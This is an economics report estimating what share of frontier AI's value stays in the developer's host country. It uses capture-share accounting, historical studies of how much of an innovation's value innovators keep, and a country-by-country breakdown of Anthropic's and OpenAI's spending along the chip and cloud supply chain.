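# How Much of Frontier AI's Economic Value Stays in the Host Country

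## What counts as value captured by a host country?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a few companies train them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), lists the largest. They are American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) or Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.AI), with the notable exception of Mistral in France. People and businesses worldwide use these companies' products, so the host country, where a developer has its headquarters and main regulator, receives only part of the benefit. The size of that part matters for industrial and tax policy. It may also matter to a government deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept from AI, since the host would bear part of the harm too.

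### What frontier developers sell, and where

Developers earn most of their money by selling access through an application programming interface (API) and subscriptions to finished products such as ChatGPT. An API lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive an answer. Developers charge for API access by the token, a unit of roughly one word, and for subscriptions by the month or year. Licences, like the one that lets Microsoft build OpenAI's models into its own services, are less common.

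Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, filed to list its shares in October 2026, so its accounts are unusually visible. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the prospectus, gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, with 79% from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. About 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months supplied 74% of revenue in that period, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore comes from businesses. The mix is probably different at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users.

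"An American model" can mean several things, because the headquarters, data centres, shareholders and users need not be in the same country. Anthropic's host is the United States, since it is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco. The computers that run a model may be elsewhere. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that roughly half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, and OpenAI is a partner in a very large site in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's investors include GIC and Temasek of Singapore, MGX of Abu Dhabi and the Qatar Investment Authority. As for users, the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to figures from a leaked draft of the prospectus relayed by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) in *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌*.

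Control of a developer is also separate from economic gain. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company of the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust can elect most of the board. The special shares that carry these powers have no economic rights. The people who run a frontier developer and the people who receive its profits can therefore be almost entirely different groups, in different countries, and only those who receive the profits matter for counting who gains.

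### Adding up the gains

The total value of an AI system is what the world gains from it minus what some people lose, and it has six components.

| Item | What it measures | What decides the country |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | What the service is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it | Where the consumers live |
| User-firm gain | The extra profit or output a business gets from AI, after paying for it and after tax | Where the firm's owners, staff and customers live |
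| Rent to capital, after tax | Income of developers' and suppliers' owners above what would keep their capital in its present use | Where the shareholders live |
| Rent to labour, after tax | Pay above what would keep staff in their present jobs | Where the staff live |
| Taxes | Extra public revenue because of the AI, net of revenue that falls away | Which government collects |
| Losses to the displaced (subtracted) | Income that workers and rival firms lose, allowing for what they earn next | Where they live |

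With a letter for each item in the order of the table, the world total is:

W = C + F + K + L + T − D

The capture share is the host's part of every item (marked h) over that total:

s = (Cₕ + Fₕ + Kₕ + Lₕ + Tₕ − Dₕ) ÷ W

In economics, rent is the amount someone earns above what they could earn from their next best option. If an engineer earns $500,000 at a frontier developer and could earn $300,000 elsewhere, the rent is $200,000, because the engineer would have earned the other $300,000 anyway. For the same reason, most of the electricity bill and the ordinary return on a building don't count as value captured. They are costs of producing the gain, and they count only to the extent that someone earns more from AI than from the next best use.

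A measure of value captured should also subtract the losses of displaced workers. Suppose a firm replaces a $60,000 employee with a $10,000 AI service, and the employee finds another job at $45,000. The firm gains $50,000 and the employee loses $15,000, for a combined gain of $35,000. Leaving out the loss would count a transfer from the employee to the firm as new wealth. It can also distort each country's share, since the firm and the employee may be in different countries. If the losses are large enough, W approaches zero or becomes negative, and a country's share of it is no longer meaningful.

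Taxes are easy to count twice. If a developer makes $30 of profit before tax and pays $6 of it in corporate tax, its shareholders have $24 left. Adding the tax to the pre-tax profit would give $36, which counts the $6 twice. Counting only pre-tax profit would give the right world total but would not show who received it. If half the shareholders live abroad, the host country gets $12 through its residents and $6 through its treasury, or 60% of the profit. Splitting pre-tax profit by where shareholders live would give the host country 50%, and assigning it all to the headquarters would give 100%. The formula therefore counts profits and pay after tax and adds the tax separately. A rise in a company's share price can also lead to double counting, because it reflects profits that investors expect later. The sum can include the price rise or those profits, but not both.

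### A sale to a French firm

Suppose a French firm pays $100 to use an American model that is worth $300 to it. The firm is $200 better off. If its owners, staff and customers are French, that $200 stays in France, however the $100 is divided.

The American share of the gain from this sale therefore has a ceiling. Let R be the part of the $100 that pays for resources that have an equally good use elsewhere. The world gains 300 − R, and the United States can receive at most 100 − R, even if the developer has no foreign shareholders, suppliers or tax bills. The ceiling is one-third if R is zero and 23% ($60 out of $260) if R is $40.

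If the buyer in the example is American, the $200 stays in the host country and the American share is at least two-thirds. If the buyer is French but the model is worth only $110 to it, France keeps $10 and the ceiling for the United States rises to 91%. The American share therefore depends heavily on where users are and on the ratio between what a model is worth to them and what its developer can charge. Neither has much to do with how good the model is compared with its rivals, except that a close rival tends to push the price down.

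Dividing the $100 takes a good deal more information:

- how much of it the developer passes on to cloud companies, chip designers and chip manufacturers, and where those are
- who owns the developer and its suppliers
- which governments tax the profits and the pay, and at what effective rate
- how much of the pay is rent.

Whether the price stays at $100 depends on how soon a cheaper imitator or a freely downloadable model appears. A full estimate of the capture share has to account for all of this across millions of buyers.

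The capture share measures what residents of the host country receive from AI, including what they would still receive if the developer were elsewhere, so it does not isolate the benefit of hosting the developer. An American firm that gains $200 from an American model might gain nearly as much from an equally good French one. If the developer moved, the country would lose mainly rent and tax.

### Revenue, valuation, GDP and national income

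Published figures on AI rarely measure any of the six items directly. The four that people quote most often each measure something else.

Revenue is the money customers pay. The French sale adds $100 to it whether the developer makes or loses money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to the amended prospectus as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The $100 figure also depends partly on an accounting choice. In 2025 Anthropic sold 47% of its output through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Anthropic counts the full dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a marketing cost. According to 金融界, OpenAI has told investors that this practice inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, while Anthropic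 answers that it is the principal seller and follows established rules. Whether or not the platforms' share is included, revenue leaves out the French firm's $200 and doesn't show where the $100 goes next.

A company's valuation is what investors would pay today for all the profits they expect its owners to receive. It can bear little relation to current results. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which is reportedly seeking a valuation above $2 trillion, had 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and a loss of $42 billion. The losses are also a misleading guide to value. Of the $104.0 billion net loss that Sacra records for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Such liabilities generally grow when the company becomes more valuable, and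 the accounts record that growth as a loss. Valuation also excludes what users, staff, suppliers and governments gain, and it depends on forecasts that may be wrong.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces on its territory, whoever owns the producer. If a data centre in the United States serves the French firm, the sale is an American export and adds $100 to US GDP, less any imported inputs. The imports are large. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that technology investment contributed more than one percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. They also point out that when an American business uses AI as an input, the purchase does not add to GDP directly, and any effect comes later through what the business produces. GDP excludes consumer surplus but includes profits that belong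 to foreigners.

National income corrects the second fault. It measures what a country's residents receive, by adding their earnings from abroad to GDP and subtracting what foreigners earn in the country. When a fund in Singapore collects a dividend from an American developer, the dividend counts toward Singapore's national income, although the production behind it was part of US GDP. National income comes closest of the four measures to the capture share. But it omits consumer surplus, and it counts all the pay and profit in the industry, including the large part that the same people and capital would have earned without AI.

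### Two intuitions about who gains

Many people expect the leading country to take most of the gains because it has the companies and much of the talent and capital, and because customers elsewhere start with its products. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as the starting assumption of much of the analysis and gives some evidence for it. As of August 2025, American models received 93% of visits to the large language model websites tracked by the research organisation RAND. The United States is also a very large customer for its own models, so a good part of the users' gain stays in the country.

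The opposite intuition is that most of the gains go abroad. The same article argues that the United States and China "will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries". Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them. A country's use of AI also does not depend much on whether it develops AI. In a Microsoft comparison of the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth.

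Neither set of facts settles the matter. Website visits show market share, which bears on who receives the $100 but not on the $200. A ranking by share of population puts a small country above a large one whose residents may gain far more in total, and leaves out how much each user gains.

The two intuitions can also both be true, because they tend to concern different parts of the total value. American companies could earn nearly all the industry's profit while the United States received less than half of the total benefit. This would happen if there were many foreign users and they gained several times what they paid, but not if most heavy users were American or if developers could charge close to what their models are worth.

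## What share of an innovation's value do innovators usually keep?

If users receive most of AI's value, AI will resemble earlier technologies. A widely cited estimate, from the Yale economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), is that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Buyers received most of the rest through lower prices.

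### How Nordhaus reached 2.2%

Nordhaus measures what he calls Schumpeterian profits, which are profits above the normal return to investment and risk-taking. A company has none if its research earns only what investors would expect from an equally risky project. The concept is similar to the rent to capital in the sum set out earlier.

In the model, an old technology makes a product at cost C₀, and competition keeps the price at that cost. An innovation lowers the cost to C₁. The innovator can keep a fraction α of the saving, so the new price is:

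P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁)

The appropriability of an innovation, α, is the fraction of the cost saving that the innovator keeps in the first year. If the cost falls from $100 to $80 and α is 7%, the price becomes $81.40, so the innovator earns $1.40 on each unit and the buyer saves $18.60. The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire, competitors copy the innovation and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes that it decays at a rate λ of 20% a year, so 7% becomes 2.6% after five years and 0.9% after ten.

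Company accounts don't list Schumpeterian profits separately, so Nordhaus had to infer α. If innovators keep a large part of the value they create, profit margins should be higher when productivity grows faster. When productivity grows steadily at h a year, the model predicts an extra margin of αh ÷ (λ − h). Nordhaus compared margins with productivity growth in American nonfarm business, using eight versions of the calculation. In the four that fit a straight line, margins were about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point of productivity growth. His eight estimates of α range from 5.9% to 10.4%, and he takes 7% as the central figure.

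The last step turns a first-year share into a lifetime share. Nordhaus uses a discount rate r of 10% and economic growth g of 3%. An innovation that saves society $1 in its first year, with the saving growing in line with the economy, has a present value of 1 ÷ (r − g), or $14.30. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents and also decays, so its present value is 0.07 ÷ (r − g + λ), or 26 cents. The general formula is:

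innovator's lifetime share = α(r − g) ÷ (r − g + λ)

This gives 1.8%, slightly less than the published 2.2%. Nordhaus doesn't print his formula, but he probably used the mean of his eight estimates of α, 8.3%, which gives 2.2%. The choice of period matters more than this discrepancy. With α at 7%, the innovator's share averages 4.4% over the first five years, which may be the more relevant figure for a government with a short horizon.

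### How far to trust the figure

Nordhaus assumed a decay rate of 20% because he couldn't estimate it together with α, and 20% fits data on how long companies keep renewing their patents. In the straight-line versions, α is the measured coefficient times the assumed decay rate (e.g. 0.391 × 0.2 = 7.8%), so a decay rate of 40% would double α. The lifetime share is much less sensitive to the decay rate, because profits that start higher also disappear sooner. It ranges from 1.3% to 3.3% across all the versions and decay rates.

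The business cycle could also distort estimates of α, because profits and productivity both rise in booms, whether or not anyone has innovated. Nordhaus blames the cycle for the negative decay rates and wildly different values of α he got from a version of the model that follows margins from year to year. It could in principle inflate his main estimates too, but the versions based on ten-year averages, which smooth out booms and recessions, give higher values of α (9% to 10%) than the annual ones.

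An economy-wide average also covers very different industries. Productivity growth includes gains that nobody can own, such as those from better weather forecasts, and these pull the average down. Drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines while their patents last. Farming productivity has grown very rapidly without high profits for farmers or farm equipment makers. The average alone doesn't indicate which of these a frontier AI developer will resemble.

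Nordhaus also leaves out normal returns and wages. If a company spends $10 on research and gets back $12 in today's money, he counts $2. A capture share leaves out normal returns too, but Nordhaus's measure also excludes any rent in the pay of scientists and engineers. That rent could be large in AI, where companies compete hard for staff.

For this report, the main limitation of the 2.2% figure is that it doesn't measure how value is divided between countries. Nordhaus compares American productivity with American profits. His data exclude the benefits of American innovations that arise abroad, and some American productivity growth comes from foreign innovations. He says it is hard to determine whether the resulting error makes the estimate too high or too low. The 2.2% is also the share kept by innovators, not by the country as a whole. Most buyers of American output are American, so the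 United States kept far more than 2.2% of the value in his data.

Nordhaus applied his result to the technology boom of the late 1990s. The market value of computer, software and communications companies rose by nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which made sense only if the companies were going to keep at least half of the value they created. If they were going to keep 7%, the increase would have been $410 billion. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, relays his suggestion that investors had overestimated appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that innovators keep. He expected it to be especially low for information, which is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. That looks too pessimistic now, at least for the winners, because Microsoft, Apple and Google have each earned very large profits for two decades since. His suggestion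 is still a useful warning against treating an AI company's valuation as a measure of the value it will keep.

### Private and social returns to research

Later studies report much higher shares, mostly because they measure something else.

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) finds that the return to society from a firm's research is at least twice the return to the firm. When a company does research, other companies learn from it and become more productive, while its competitors lose sales. The study separates these effects by classifying each American firm in its data by both the technologies it patents and the markets it sells in. In an example from the paper's 2010 draft, IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola patented in similar fields, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors.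 A scientific breakthrough could make all the firms in a field spend more on research and do better at the same time, which would look like learning. The study therefore uses changes in federal and state tax credits, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to such breakthroughs.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 1,985 firms and to 2015. They estimate that an extra dollar of accumulated research raises total output by 57.7 cents a year and the firm's own output by 13.6 cents. The figures in the 2013 paper were 55.0 and 20.7 cents, so the firm's share fell from 38% to 24%.

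Only about 3.5 cents of a firm's 13.6-cent return is new output from its own research. The other 10.1 cents is business taken from competitors, a figure that rests partly on the assumption that half of the competitors' loss in market value reflects lost output. A country gains from this business only if the competitors are foreign, since sales taken from a domestic rival are a transfer within the country. The world as a whole is no richer in either case.

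Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing spillovers altogether. They suppose that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research spending but reaches every later level of income a year late. The ratio of benefit to cost is:

ρ = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

Here g is growth in income per person (1.8% a year in the United States), r is the discount rate (5%) and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of GDP (2.7%). The result is $13.30 of benefit for each dollar spent. The figure falls to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to arrive, and to between $4.00 and $5.30 if growth also requires investment in new equipment. Correcting for mismeasured inflation and including gains in health raise it again. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a conservative estimate. These estimates assume that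 research causes the growth, although Jones and Summers argue that the return would still be large if half of productivity growth needed no investment.

Jones and Summers' figures imply a rough share for innovators, although their paper doesn't divide the benefit between innovators and everyone else. If innovators on average just break even, they receive 7.5% of the benefit when each dollar spent yields $13.30, or 20% when it yields $5.

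| Source | What the innovator receives | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, first year | Profit above the normal return | Cost saving from the innovation | 7% |
| Nordhaus, lifetime | The same, discounted | The same, discounted | 2.2% |
| Bloom and colleagues | Whole return on an extra dollar of research | Extra output at all firms in the data | 38% |
| Lucking and colleagues | The same, with data to 2015 | The same | 24% |
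| Implied by Jones and Summers | Recovery of research costs only | Extra national income | 7.5% to 20% |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. The studies of firms count sales taken from rivals and the whole return, including the part that covers the cost of the research. They also count benefits only at the firms in their data, which are US-listed companies that hold patents, so they miss much of what consumers and foreigners gain. Of the four figures, Nordhaus's is closest to the rent to capital in a capture share.

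### When the benefits cross borders

A country's share includes what its own users and other firms gain, so it can be far higher than its innovators' share. *International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1993) estimates that about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies goes to their trade partners, which leaves about three-quarters at home.

The study covers 22 rich countries from 1971 to 1990. It relates each country's productivity to two stocks of accumulated business research, one domestic and one foreign. The foreign stock is an average over the country's trading partners, weighted by their shares of its imports. If a country's productivity rises when its partners do more research, Coe and Helpman interpret the rise as a spillover.

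The size of the effect depends on the data and method. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2008) repeated the exercise with 24 countries and data to 2004. In the simplest version, a 1% increase in foreign research was associated with 0.21% higher productivity, compared with 0.09% in the original. A larger effect means more of the benefit goes abroad. The effect shrinks once the calculation accounts for years of schooling. The paper also cites a reanalysis of the original data by Kao and colleagues (1999), in which the preferred method found no significant effect of foreign research.

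In *International Technology Diffusion* (2004), a survey of the field, Keller notes that he had found effects about as large when he replaced the real import shares with random numbers. Foreign research may well raise productivity, but the results don't show that it does so through trade. He adds that few studies deal fully with the possibility that research and productivity rise together for some other reason. So the one-quarter figure is a rough indication at best, and it excludes benefits to most of the world's population.

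Eaton and Kortum (1999), in *International technology diffusion*, use patents instead of trade. Patenting in a foreign country costs money, so inventors do it mainly where they expect an invention to be useful and protection to be worthwhile. Eaton and Kortum use data on patents, productivity and research in the five leading research economies to infer how quickly ideas spread. They find that foreign research is about two-thirds as potent as domestic research in raising a country's productivity.

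Given that finding, the home share depends heavily on the size of the country. Suppose each economy gains in proportion to its size and to the potency of the research there, which is ⅔ as high abroad as at home. If the inventing country makes up 40% of the combined economy, it gets 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + ⅔ × 0.6), or half of the benefit. A country with 10% gets only 14%. By this reasoning, a large host such as the United States or China keeps much more of the benefit of its own inventions than Britain or France would, even if its companies are no better at charging for them.

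Revenue from inventions was far more concentrated at home than the benefits were. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the work, estimates that about half of American productivity growth came from foreign technology, but that American investors earned 98% of the revenue from their inventions inside the United States. These estimates come from one fitted model, and Keller warns that such models rest on strong assumptions that are very difficult to test.

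AI developers already differ from this pattern. Customers outside the United States supplied more than a third of Anthropic's sales in 2025. A foreign firm that wants to use a frontier model can buy access directly from the developer, whereas in the period that Eaton and Kortum studied, foreign firms often learned from an invention without paying its inventor.

### Who profits within the supply chain

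Even when payment for an innovation reaches the country where it originated, the innovator may not keep the money. The economist David Teece explained why in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). To earn money from an invention, a company usually needs what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, a sales network, after-sales service or compatible products. If the invention is hard to copy, the inventor can hire or build these assets on good terms. If it is easy to copy and the assets are scarce, their owners can take most of the profit.

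Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI brought to market in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training, servicing and support for such a complicated machine. EMI, unlike General Electric and other competitors, had little capacity to provide these in the United States, the main market. It lost its lead within a few years and then left the business. Britain, like EMI, lost most of the profit, although British patients continued to benefit from scanners.

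Apple's iPod shows the opposite outcome. Jason Dedrick, Kenneth Kraemer and Greg Linden, who study electronics supply chains, used the parts list of a 2005 model that sold for $299 to estimate each company's gross margin. Apple's margin was about $80, and American distributors and retailers received about $75. Parts and assembly cost about $144, of which roughly half was for a Japanese hard drive and only a few dollars were for assembly in China. More than half of the price of an iPod sold in the United States therefore stayed with American companies, although the device counted as a Chinese export. Their later study of the iPhone 4 found that Apple kept about 58% of the price as gross profit, while Chinese workers received less than 2%.

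Apple had invented few of the components. It owned the design, the brand, the software and the music store, which were much harder to replace than an assembly line. Control of these scarce assets mattered more than making the original inventions, as we would expect from Teece's argument.

The iPod and iPhone figures are shares of the price, like the division of the $100 in the French example, so they leave out the buyer's gain. They assign each company's margin to the country where it is headquartered, regardless of who owns its stock. The margins are gross, so Apple still had to pay for research and marketing out of its margin.

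For AI, the obvious complementary assets are computing capacity and access to customers. Amazon and Google, which resell Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms, own a good deal of both. The developer loses income to whichever companies own these assets, but the United States, as the host country, loses it only when the owners are foreign, such as Taiwanese or Dutch suppliers.

### Applying these base rates to AI

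The base rate from similar past cases suggests that developers' excess profits will be a small part of AI's lifetime value. They would be a large part only under quite extreme conditions. In Nordhaus's formula, an innovator that starts by keeping half of the value, seven times his central estimate, ends up with only 13% over the innovation's lifetime. If the innovator's share decayed at 50% a year, which is possible if imitators in AI are fast, the figure would be 6%. Releasing a better model every few months doesn't change this, because the developer's share of each new gain decays in the same way.

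The national share then depends mostly on where users are. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that all the developer's profit stays in the host country and the host's residents receive 40% of the gains to users. The host country gets 41% of the total value if the developer keeps 2%, and 54% if the developer keeps 24%. Changing the users' location has a larger effect. With the developer still keeping 2%, the host's share rises from 22% if its residents receive 20% of users' gains to 61% if they receive 60%. These user shares are invented, and surveys of what AI is worth to people in different countries are a better way to estimate them than any historical average.

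History is a weaker guide to how much a particular developer can charge. A customer who buys access to a closed model gets its answers but not its trained parameters, so the model is harder to copy than a new machine that a buyer can take apart. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which also supports prices. But several of those companies sell close substitutes, and Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Nordhaus points out that the computer, electronics and information industries as a whole also lost money in 2000, while their technology was spreading quickly.

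The historical estimates also leave out losses to displaced workers. This omission may have had little effect on an average over half a century in which most displaced workers eventually found other jobs. It could matter much more for a technology that replaces many kinds of work at once, and the country whose users gain the most might also have the largest losses to subtract.

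## Which countries earn the money spent on frontier AI?

Anthropic spends slightly more than it earns, and OpenAI spends about twice what it earns. Apart from staff and marketing costs, most of the money goes first to American cloud companies and chip designers, which pay part of it to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere. Under the assumptions below, the United States receives about $86 of every $100 a developer spends.

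### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Sacra reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Both figures agree with other accounts of the company's filings. Rijo quotes revenue of $16,286 million for the first half and $16,956 million for the third quarter, a total of $33,242 million. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the computing bill for the first half at $8.9 billion, which brings the total to $18.8 billion when added to Sacra's $9.9 billion for the third quarter.

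Computing therefore took 57 cents of each dollar of revenue. This share has varied a lot. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing, or about $1.60 per dollar of revenue, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. It fell to about 72 cents in the first quarter of 2026 and 48 cents in the second, then rose to 58 cents in the third. In that third quarter, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of capacity at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts.

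According to Downing, Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development. Serving customers thus cost less than 18 cents per dollar of revenue. Suppliers' income from Anthropic depends more on its plans for future models than on how much people use current ones, and a slowdown in training would hurt suppliers in every country before it hurt users.

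Anthropic's other costs came to $15.7 billion over the nine months. They include pay, marketing, the commissions that Amazon and Google charge for reselling its models, and about $2 billion to match employees' donations to charity. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that without stock-based pay and the charitable charges, Anthropic's operating margin would have been 15% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the second.

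OpenAI's finances are harder to see, because the company has put off a stock market listing until 2027 and the available figures come from press reports. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss was about $10.9 billion, a figure that EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives from profit margins reported by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for each dollar it took in, compared with $1.03 at Anthropic. These reports don't separate computing from other costs.

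Anthropic's revenue includes its cloud partners' commissions, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some channels, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains. If the commissions were still at their 2025 level, leaving them out would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.7 billion, which is still well above OpenAI's.

Because of these losses, suppliers receive more money than AI users pay. Investors covered more than half of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter. A chip factory in Taiwan can earn a lot from AI for years before the developers make a profit, and it keeps that income even if they never make one.

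### Who supplies the computing

Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*). The largest named suppliers are all American. Anthropic must pay Google about $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion, even if it never uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It may also pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). An earlier draft of the prospectus listed $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom.

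Foreign companies earn their part further down the supply chain. A cloud provider buys servers full of AI chips. The chip designer, usually Nvidia, has no factories for its best chips, so it pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them and buys fast memory from companies such as SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC and SK Hynix buy circuit-printing machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Other companies assemble the servers, build the data center and supply the electricity.

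The table gives a leading company at each step and its operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. All the margins except Anthropic's are rounded and based on the companies' 2025 results.

| Step | Leading company | Country | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | United States | −3% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Cloud provider | Amazon Web Services | United States | 35% |
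| Chip designer | Nvidia | United States | 60% |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC | Taiwan | 50% |
| Memory maker | SK Hynix | South Korea | 50% |
| Equipment maker | ASML | Netherlands | 35% |
| Server assembler | Foxconn | Taiwan | 3% |
| Builder | Turner | United States (German parent) | 3% to 4% |
| Power company | Dominion Energy | United States | Regulated: just under 10% a year on shareholders' capital |

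Margins are high where buyers have few alternatives. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main hardware industries as oligopolies, and note that a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs know-how that rivals struggle to reproduce. Assemblers and builders have many competitors. Teece's argument about complementary assets predicts this pattern, although he might not have expected the developer to have the lowest margins.

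These margins cover whole companies, and the AI part of the business could be more profitable or less. Amazon's cloud, for example, also hosts ordinary websites. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a data centre costs about $4.5 million for each rack of 72 Nvidia chips, including the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. At October 2025 list prices, the same rack rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so it would pay for itself in roughly a year. But customers as large as Anthropic negotiate discounts on long contracts, so cloud companies probably earn much less from them than they would at list prices.

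### Why imported servers add little to American GDP

Statisticians usually measure GDP by adding up what people buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys an imported server rack for $3 million, investment and imports both rise by $3 million, and GDP doesn't change. Statisticians subtract the import when calculating GDP only because the investment figure already includes the foreign-made rack. A rack and its share of the data centre cost $4.5 million, of which about $3 million is for the rack. If the rack is imported and everything else is American, the project adds about $1.5 million to US GDP while it is being built.

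Carpinelli and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole country. They take the contribution of investment in computers, related equipment and software to GDP growth, and subtract the contribution of imported computers and parts. This reduces the figure for the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Over the nine months, technology investment supplied about a fifth of American growth. That is a large share for a category that makes up about 4% of GDP, but much smaller than claimed at the time, when AI was said to be responsible for nearly all growth.

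Server imports almost doubled from the same nine months of 2024. They came largely from Mexico and Vietnam, neither of which designs or makes the chips. Total computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, while investment in computers grew at 104%. Some buyers were probably stocking up before new tariffs. A server in a warehouse counts as an import but not yet as investment, so subtracting imports from investment may make the first quarter look worse than it was.

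The larger problem is that trade statistics record where a product crossed the border, not who earned the money. A server that arrives from Mexico may contain $2 million of chips designed in California, and its import price includes Nvidia's profit. In principle, that profit comes back into US GDP as a separate export, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the official figures may not capture all of it.

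They also try a second method, which adds up the value that technology industries produce inside the United States. This puts the contribution at 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 after subtracting imports. Missing profits explain at most part of the gap, because these industries do much besides AI and the second method counts the services they sell as well as new equipment.

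Once a data centre opens, its services add to GDP when consumers or foreigners buy them. American exports of computer services, which include cloud computing of all kinds, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, 11% more than a year earlier. But servers wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the host country keeps importing replacements.

### Dividing $100 by country

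To see how much money leaves the country, suppose a developer has Anthropic's mix of costs and rents Nvidia servers in an American data centre. The first split below comes from Anthropic's accounts, and the costs of the rack come from the Bank of Italy study. The cloud provider's and Nvidia's margins are close to their 2025 results, and the other figures are assumptions.

- The developer spends $55 on computing and $45 on everything else, with $4 of the $45 going to staff and services abroad.
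- The cloud provider keeps 35% of the $55, or $19, and spends the other $36.
- If servers last five years and the rest of the data centre fifteen, the $36 consists of $24 for servers, $4 for the building and its equipment, $4 for electricity and $4 for maintenance and other running costs. About $1 of the building money pays for imported equipment.
- Nvidia receives $20 of the $24 for servers. It keeps $15 and pays $2 to TSMC, $2 to SK Hynix and $1 to suppliers in other countries.
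- The last $4 pays for assembly and other parts, half of it to Taiwanese companies.

The same assumptions can also divide $100 spent on building and equipping a data centre, of which about $67 goes on servers.

| Country | $100 of a developer's costs | $100 spent on a new data centre |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $86 | $67 |
| Taiwan | $4 | $11 |
| South Korea | $2 | $6 |
| Elsewhere | $8 | $16 |

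ASML's income passes through Taiwan and South Korea first. If the two chipmakers reinvest a third of their revenue and ASML gets a fifth of that, about 25 cents of the developer's $100 reaches the Netherlands.

The American figure in the first column is fairly robust. If Nvidia kept half its revenue after paying for production, instead of three-quarters, the United States would receive $81. If the cloud provider's margin were 10%, the figure would be $82, and with both changes it would be $75. Moving the data centre abroad would also reduce it to about $75, because the United States would lose the income from construction, electricity and maintenance, and a local partner might take some of the cloud profit.

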